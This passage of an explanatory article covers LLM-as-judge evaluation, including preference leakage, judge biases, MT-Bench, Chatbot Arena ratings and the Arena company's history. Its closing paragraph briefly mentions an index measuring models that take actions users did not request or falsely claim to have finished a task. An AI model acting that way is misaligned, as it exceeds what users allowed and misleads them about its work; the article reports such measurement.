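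The student models seem to have picked up their teachers' style. Judge models could not recognise their own students' answers better than chance, but a small program trained for this identified the right student 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%. Gudibande and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that imitation models copy layout and tone most readily.

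The link between teacher and judge was less direct for Vicuna, because ChatGPT wrote the training data and GPT-4 judged the answers. The closest experiment used judges from the same families as the teachers but from different series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo for GPT-4o's student, and the leakage score was only 2.8%. Leakage would not necessarily have raised the 92% figure, because a preference for OpenAI's style would have helped ChatGPT as well as Vicuna. It is more likely to have raised Vicuna's score relative to that of Google's Bard, which Vicuna nearly matched.

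Li and colleagues did not measure the effect on the March 2023 scores. They found that three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 was the judge, than in Chatbot Arena, where people voted. With only three models, a difference this small could easily have other causes.

### How often GPT-4 agreed with people

The best defence of GPT-4 as a judge is that it usually agreed with people. Zheng and colleagues had 58 expert annotators, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models on MT-Bench. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators 85% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 81% of the time. When annotators who disagreed with GPT-4 were shown its explanation, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

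Wang and colleagues got a much less favourable result. Three of them compared Vicuna's and ChatGPT's answers to each of the 80 original questions and recorded a win, tie or loss. GPT-4, with the original prompt, matched their majority verdict 52.7% of the time, while individual annotators matched it 71.7% of the time. The comparison of the two studies below uses the MT-Bench figures for the first turn of each conversation.

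| Who agreed with whom | MT-Bench, without ties | MT-Bench, with ties | Vicuna v. ChatGPT, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a single annotator | 85% | 66% | – |
| Two annotators with each other | 81% | 63% | – |
| GPT-4 with the majority | 85% | 67% | 52.7% |
| An annotator with the majority | 90% | 81% | 71.7% |

Ties account for much of the difference. The 85% agreement figure leaves out every comparison that either side called a tie. These include the cases where GPT-4 was least reliable, in which its verdict changed with the order of the answers. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement with the majority on MT-Bench falls to 67%.

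Most of the remaining gap comes from the prompt. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, and ran each comparison with the answers in both orders. When Wang and colleagues made similar changes, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 52.7% to 62.5%, within five points of the MT-Bench figure. The choice of chatbots could account for the rest, because Vicuna and ChatGPT were fairly close in quality, while the MT-Bench comparisons included very unequal pairs. In MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with people, excluding ties, ranged from about 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal.

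The human agreement figures also need careful reading. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. The comparison of 85% with 81% therefore favors GPT-4. Comparing each annotator with the majority overstates human agreement, because the annotator's own vote helps decide the majority. With three annotators, at least two must match any majority, so their average agreement cannot fall below 66.7% on questions that have one. The 71.7% that Wang and colleagues report is only five points above this minimum. If all 80 questions had a majority, the three annotators were unanimous on 12. People evidently found it hard to choose between Vicuna and ChatGPT, which partly explains GPT-4's low agreement with them.

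Both results can therefore be right. GPT-4 judged clear differences well, but the 90% claim rested on a close comparison using the original prompt, so the 52.7% figure is more relevant to that claim.

### Judges in 2025 and 2026

Agreement with people is a poor test of a judge when people can't easily tell which answer is right. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested judges on 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where one answer is correct and the other contains an error. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, so their style offered few clues about which was correct. A judge had to pick the correct answer whichever order the two appeared in, and GPT-4o as a judge did only slightly better than guessing.

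Judges have since become much better at such questions. In spring 2026, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (*Reliability without Validity*) tested 21 judges, including the following six. They counted single verdicts, a more lenient rule than Tan and colleagues'. Position bias here is how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%, in percentage points.

| Judge | Agreement with people on MT-Bench, without ties | Correct on JudgeBench | Position bias |
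|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 83.2% | 66.7% | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B (2025) | 81.0% | 64.5% | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 82.9% | 83.8% | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 83.6% | 81.2% | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 84.8% | 95.6% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 84.9% | 96.4% | 3.8 |

On MT-Bench, the best judges of 2026 agree with people about as often as GPT-4 did in 2023, probably because people disagree with one another, which limits how high any judge can score. The JudgeBench results are a better measure of progress, though they may understate it because Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning.

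They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. It equals (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa on MT-Bench is only 0.51, and Norman and colleagues attribute the contrast with 84.9% to chance agreement. Chance cannot be the whole explanation, because with three equally likely verdicts, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77, and a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement. GPT-4's agreement in 2023 was also about that level when ties were included, so the kappa figures probably count the ties that the percentages leave out.

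A judge with a small average position bias can also change many verdicts when the order of the answers is reversed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Norman and colleagues put the bias of MiniMax-M2.7 at 2 points. On a different set of questions, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that the same model changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed. Older and smaller judges can be far worse. Awuni and colleagues tested a panel of models from 2024, which reversed 55.4% of its verdicts. A judge that chose at random would reverse only half, so these judges must have been responding to position.

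The findings on length depend on how researchers test for it. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. However, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that adding a fixed piece of harmless padding swayed MiniMax's models about 13% of the time and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B 54.7% of the time.

Repeating the test does not remove a bias. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues ran it again, yet it had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges. A majority vote among copies of one judge helps little, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. The vote of five copies of Qwen3-1.7B was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single copy.

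Training a judge to ignore order, length and formatting moderately improves its agreement with human verdicts. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) raised an 8B model's agreement from 69.6% to 76.8% with such training. Biases of a few points still matter when models' scores are close. The 6.7-point family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the AlpacaEval top ten they examined.

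## MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena and what they showed about Vicuna

LMSYS replaced the Vicuna benchmark with two new tests in less than three months. The first, Chatbot Arena, opened on 24 April 2023 and is a public website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) introduced it in a post, *Chatbot Arena*. They wrote that the GPT-4 evaluation they had used for Vicuna offered no good way to rank many models, or to place a new one among them after relatively few comparisons.

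Critics had pointed out that Arena users asked few hard questions, and LMSYS agreed in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023), published on 25 May. It added that ordinary users often cannot tell which answer to a hard question is better, and announced plans to have experts write questions and judge answers. In June, LMSYS released MT-Bench, with questions it had written by hand in eight categories drawn from what Arena users had been asking.

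### MT-Bench

MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, ten each in writing, roleplay, extraction (pulling facts out of a text), reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. One mathematics question defines f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), then asks for an x such that f(x) = 0. The first answer is 32 − 18 − 14 = 0, so a chatbot that gets it right has already found the second answer, x = 2.

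GPT-4 usually sees and scores one answer at a time, which removes position bias. It writes a short explanation, then gives a score from 1 to 10. For mathematics problems it also receives a reference solution. A model's result is the average of 160 scores, one for each turn. Verbosity bias remains possible. Zheng and colleagues instruct GPT-4 to ignore length when it compares two answers, but not when it scores a single answer, and their single-answer prompt lists level of detail among the merits.

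LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) gave the first results, including these:

| Model | MT-Bench | First turn | Second turn | MT-Bench as % of GPT-3.5 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.99 | 8.96 | 9.03 | 113% | 86.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.94 | 8.08 | 7.81 | 100% | 70.0 |
| Vicuna-33B | 7.12 | 7.46 | 6.79 | 90% | 59.2 |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.39 | 6.81 | 5.96 | 80% | 52.1 |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.53 | – | – | 57% | 48.1 |
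| LLaMA-13B | 2.61 | – | – | 33% | 47.0 |

ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 in March 2023, so the fifth column repeats the old calculation on new questions. Vicuna-13B falls from 92% to 80%, and LLaMA-13B falls from a rough estimate of 68% to 33%. The Vicuna in this table was a later version trained on more conversations, so if anything it had an advantage over the March version.

Some of the drop may come from the new scoring method. Comparing the two turns is cleaner, because the same judge scored both with the same method. Vicuna-13B reached 84% of GPT-3.5's score on the opening questions and 76% on the follow-ups. LMSYS reached 90% on the whole test only with a model that had about two and a half times as many parameters.

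The percentage depends even more on the subject. Zheng and colleagues also compared six models' answers and calculated how often each model beat the other five, on average:

| Category | LLaMA-13B | Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 10.1% | 47.5% | 53.8% |
| Science and technology | 6.8% | 47.0% | 52.8% |
| Writing | 15.1% | 39.7% | 50.9% |
| Roleplay | 15.1% | 39.2% | 60.6% |
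| Coding | 2.1% | 36.9% | 55.0% |
| Extraction | 9.3% | 29.2% | 48.8% |
| Reasoning | 7.8% | 20.1% | 32.6% |
| Mathematics | 7.5% | 18.0% | 63.8% |

Vicuna was close to GPT-3.5 in the humanities and far behind in mathematics. Even its 18.0% win rate in mathematics overstates its ability, because two of its five opponents were the weaker LLaMA and Alpaca. MT-Bench has ten mathematics questions, while the Vicuna benchmark had three. With a different mix of questions, LMSYS could have obtained almost any percentage between Vicuna's humanities and mathematics results.

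On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the gap between Vicuna and GPT-3.5 is wider than the raw scores suggest. Vicuna's 52.1 is 74% of GPT-3.5's 70.0, but random guessing would score 25. Vicuna is 27.1 points above that level, which is 60% of GPT-3.5's 45.0. Vicuna's training closed 71% of the gap between LLaMA and GPT-3.5 on MT-Bench (3.78 of 5.33 points), but 22% on MMLU (5.1 of 23 points). The comparison is rough, because LMSYS's leaderboard took its MMLU figures from two outside collections of results, but the difference is large.

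MT-Bench almost certainly no longer separates the best models. GPT-4 already scored 8.99 out of 10 in June 2023, and models have improved a great deal since then. The questions have also been public since then, so newer models have probably seen them in training. A later paper also called *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) stressed the need for live, fresh questions, which a fixed set cannot provide. In April 2024 the group introduced Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the Arena, and reported that it separated models about three times as well as MT-Bench. MT-Bench is still useful for testing judges, because it includes human votes that researchers can compare with a judge's verdicts.

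### What more conversations added

Zheng and colleagues trained three 7B versions of Vicuna on different parts of the ShareGPT data. For the smallest set, they took conversations with at least three turns written by GPT-4, sorted them by similarity into 3,000 groups, and kept the most central conversation from each. The second set contained only the first turn of every conversation, and the third contained all the data.

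| 7B model | Training tokens | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, before fine-tuning | – | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Alpaca | 4.4 million | 40.1 | 4.54 |
| Vicuna, 3,000 selected conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna, first turns only | 184 million | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| Vicuna, all conversations | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |

The selected set had 1.3% of the full set's tokens and produced 98% of its improvement on MT-Bench, but only 18% on MMLU. A few thousand good examples were evidently enough to teach the model to answer in a way GPT-4 rated highly. But GPT-4 also wrote the selected conversations, so preference leakage may have raised the MT-Bench score of 5.95.

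The version trained only on first turns did as well as the one trained on whole conversations, although half of MT-Bench consists of follow-up questions. The replies in the first-turn training data averaged 473 tokens, against 373 in the whole conversations, which may have made up for the missing turns if GPT-4 gave longer answers higher scores.

The MMLU column conflicts with Gudibande and colleagues, whose imitation models gained nothing on MMLU from a dataset made up largely of ShareGPT conversations. Zheng and colleagues report a gain of 11.9 points for the 7B model and 5.1 for the 13B. Both groups started from LLaMA, and both gave the models five worked examples before each MMLU question. The training differed in several ways:

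- Gudibande and colleagues used at most 150 million tokens and went through them once. Zheng and colleagues used up to 370 million and went through the full set three times.
- The batches contained 32 examples in the first study and 128 in the second.
- The learning rates were 0.002 and 0.00002. Gudibande and colleagues also scaled each update to the size of the weight it changed, so these two numbers are not directly comparable.
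- Gudibande and colleagues removed non-English conversations and added ChatGPT answers from two other sources.

Any of these could matter, and the two studies do not isolate the cause. Even if the gain is real, it may have come from fine-tuning helping LLaMA use knowledge it already had, rather than from Vicuna learning new facts from ChatGPT.

### From a vote to a rating

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, and two randomly chosen, unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation or vote. According to *chatbot arena compares chatbots side by side*, a DeepLearning.AI article, voters can pick a winner, declare a tie or rule both answers bad. The site reveals the models' names after the vote. LMSYS counted only votes cast while the names were hidden.

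The votes feed into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as one half. After each vote the system compares this expectation with the actual result, S_A, and adjusts the rating:

new R_A = R_A + K · (S_A − E_A)

The constant K sets how far one vote can move a rating. In the ratings of 22 May 2023, GPT-3.5 had 1143 and Vicuna-13B had 1054, a gap of 89 points. Vicuna's expected score against GPT-3.5 is therefore 1 / (1 + 10^(89/400)) = 1 / 2.67, or about 37%. If K is 4, a win over GPT-3.5 would raise Vicuna's rating by 2.5 points and a loss would lower it by 1.5.

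The first leaderboard, which covered votes up to 1 May, ranked only nine openly available models, with Vicuna first. OpenAI's models appeared a week later, in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023).

| Votes up to | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna-13B | Vicuna's expected score against GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2023 | – | 1169 | – |
| 8 May 2023 | 1155 | 1083 | 40% |
| 22 May 2023 | 1143 | 1054 | 37% |
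| 19 June 2023 | 1130 | 1061 | 40% |

Vicuna's rating fell 86 points in the first week of May, mainly because stronger opponents had joined and each rating is meaningful only relative to the others on the same list.

In December 2023 LMSYS stopped updating ratings after each vote. Under the old method, the same votes in a different order produced slightly different ratings, and recent votes counted for more. Giving recent votes more weight makes sense for chess players, who may improve, but not for a fixed version of a model. The new method, the Bradley–Terry model, keeps the formula for expected wins and finds the ratings that make all the recorded votes most probable. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* (2023) reported that this gave much more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals. By then the Arena had more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models.

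### What the ratings say about "90%"

Vicuna's Elo rating on 22 May was 1054, 89 points below GPT-3.5's 1143. Only the difference is meaningful, because Elo ratings, like GPT-4's scores, have no true zero. The ratio of the two ratings is 92%, but its closeness to the claimed 90% is a coincidence. LMSYS's ratings average 1,000 by convention. If they averaged zero, the same votes would give Vicuna 54 and GPT-3.5 143, a ratio of 38%.

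Arena voters preferred GPT-3.5 to Vicuna, but not overwhelmingly. Vicuna's expected score of 37–40% means that it won roughly two comparisons for every three it lost. This is respectable for a 13B model that cost a few hundred dollars to fine-tune, and close to the 39% that Dettmers and colleagues' ratings implied on the Open Assistant questions.

A win rate cannot be converted into a percentage of quality, because votes do not record how much better an answer was. It also depends on which questions users ask. LMSYS noted in its second update that Vicuna could perform as well as GPT-4 on easy questions, so Vicuna's rating would have been higher if users had asked more of those. Across all questions, GPT-4 won 82% of its untied matches against Vicuna.

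The Arena also repeated one of the more surprising March results, in which Vicuna nearly equalled Google's Bard. On 22 May, Vicuna stood 12 points above PaLM 2, from the family of models that powered Bard. PaLM 2 had won 53% of its matches against Vicuna, but it ranked lower because it often lost to weaker chatbots, partly because it was cautious and refused to answer. LMSYS estimated that PaLM 2 had lost 20.9% of its battles through refusals, which probably means 20.9% of its defeats, given the other figures in the post.

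### Where human voters resemble GPT-4

Human voting removes self-preference and preference leakage, but other problems remain. LMSYS acknowledged in May 2023 that casual users punish a refusal more than a subtle error. In Gudibande and colleagues' study, style swayed crowd workers much as it swayed GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time in a sample of Arena votes, excluding ties, but this is weaker evidence that either judges quality well if both were responding to the same surface features.

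In August 2024 the Arena's researchers measured this effect. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Does Style Matter?*, added terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = (θ_A − θ_B) + β · z

Here θ is a model's strength, and z is the difference between the two answers in length and in their use of headings, lists and bold type. Fitting the formula to the votes gives estimates of β, the influence of style, and of θ with style held equal. Length had the largest influence. With the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Like the length correction for AlpacaEval, the method can remove credit that an answer deserves. It also cannot correct for factual errors that voters fail to notice.

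A company can exploit these preferences. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high Arena ranking for the model called Maverick. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The version people could download entered at around 32nd place. The Arena's operators said that Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected, and they changed their rules.

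Later that month Singh, Nan and colleagues published a broader critique, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that the Arena let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the best result, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. This inflates scores even if no variant is better than the others. If 27 variants are equally good and chance moves each measured rating by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. The paper also found that a few large companies received a disproportionate share of the Arena's data, which they could use to train models to suit its users' tastes.

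The operators replied that every developer could test models before release, that other companies were not treated unfairly just because one chose to submit more models, and that some of the paper's figures were wrong. The reply partly answers the criticism about selection, because a model that stays on the leaderboard collects new votes, which should shrink a lead it gained by chance. It does not address the criticism about unequal data.

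### The data and the company

LMSYS also used the Arena to collect conversations it could publish, having declined to publish the ShareGPT data. Visitors had to accept terms that allowed their conversations to be released, so consent was much clearer. In July 2023, LMSYS published 33,000 Arena conversations with the votes (LMSYS, 2023). LMSYS-Chat-1M followed in September, with one million conversations between users and 25 models, collected from the Vicuna demo and the Arena. Users didn't select which conversations to share, so the two datasets give a better picture of ordinary use than ShareGPT does, at least among people who seek out a site for testing chatbots.

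The Arena became a company in April 2025, founded by Anastasios Angelopoulos and two people who had worked on Vicuna, Wei-Lin Chiang and Ion Stoica. It raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, when its valuation reached $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Later that month it shortened its name from LMArena to Arena. By June its paid evaluation service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

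Arena presents itself as a neutral third party, but it sells evaluations to AI developers, including companies of the kind it ranks. These sales make the 2025 criticisms about private testing and data access more important than they were for a university project, though they don't show that the rankings are biased.

Arena released an Alignment Index alongside the October funding. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), the index measures whether models take actions the user did not request, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first ranking, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Simple preference votes would measure false claims of completion poorly, because a user who believes such a claim is likely to reward it.
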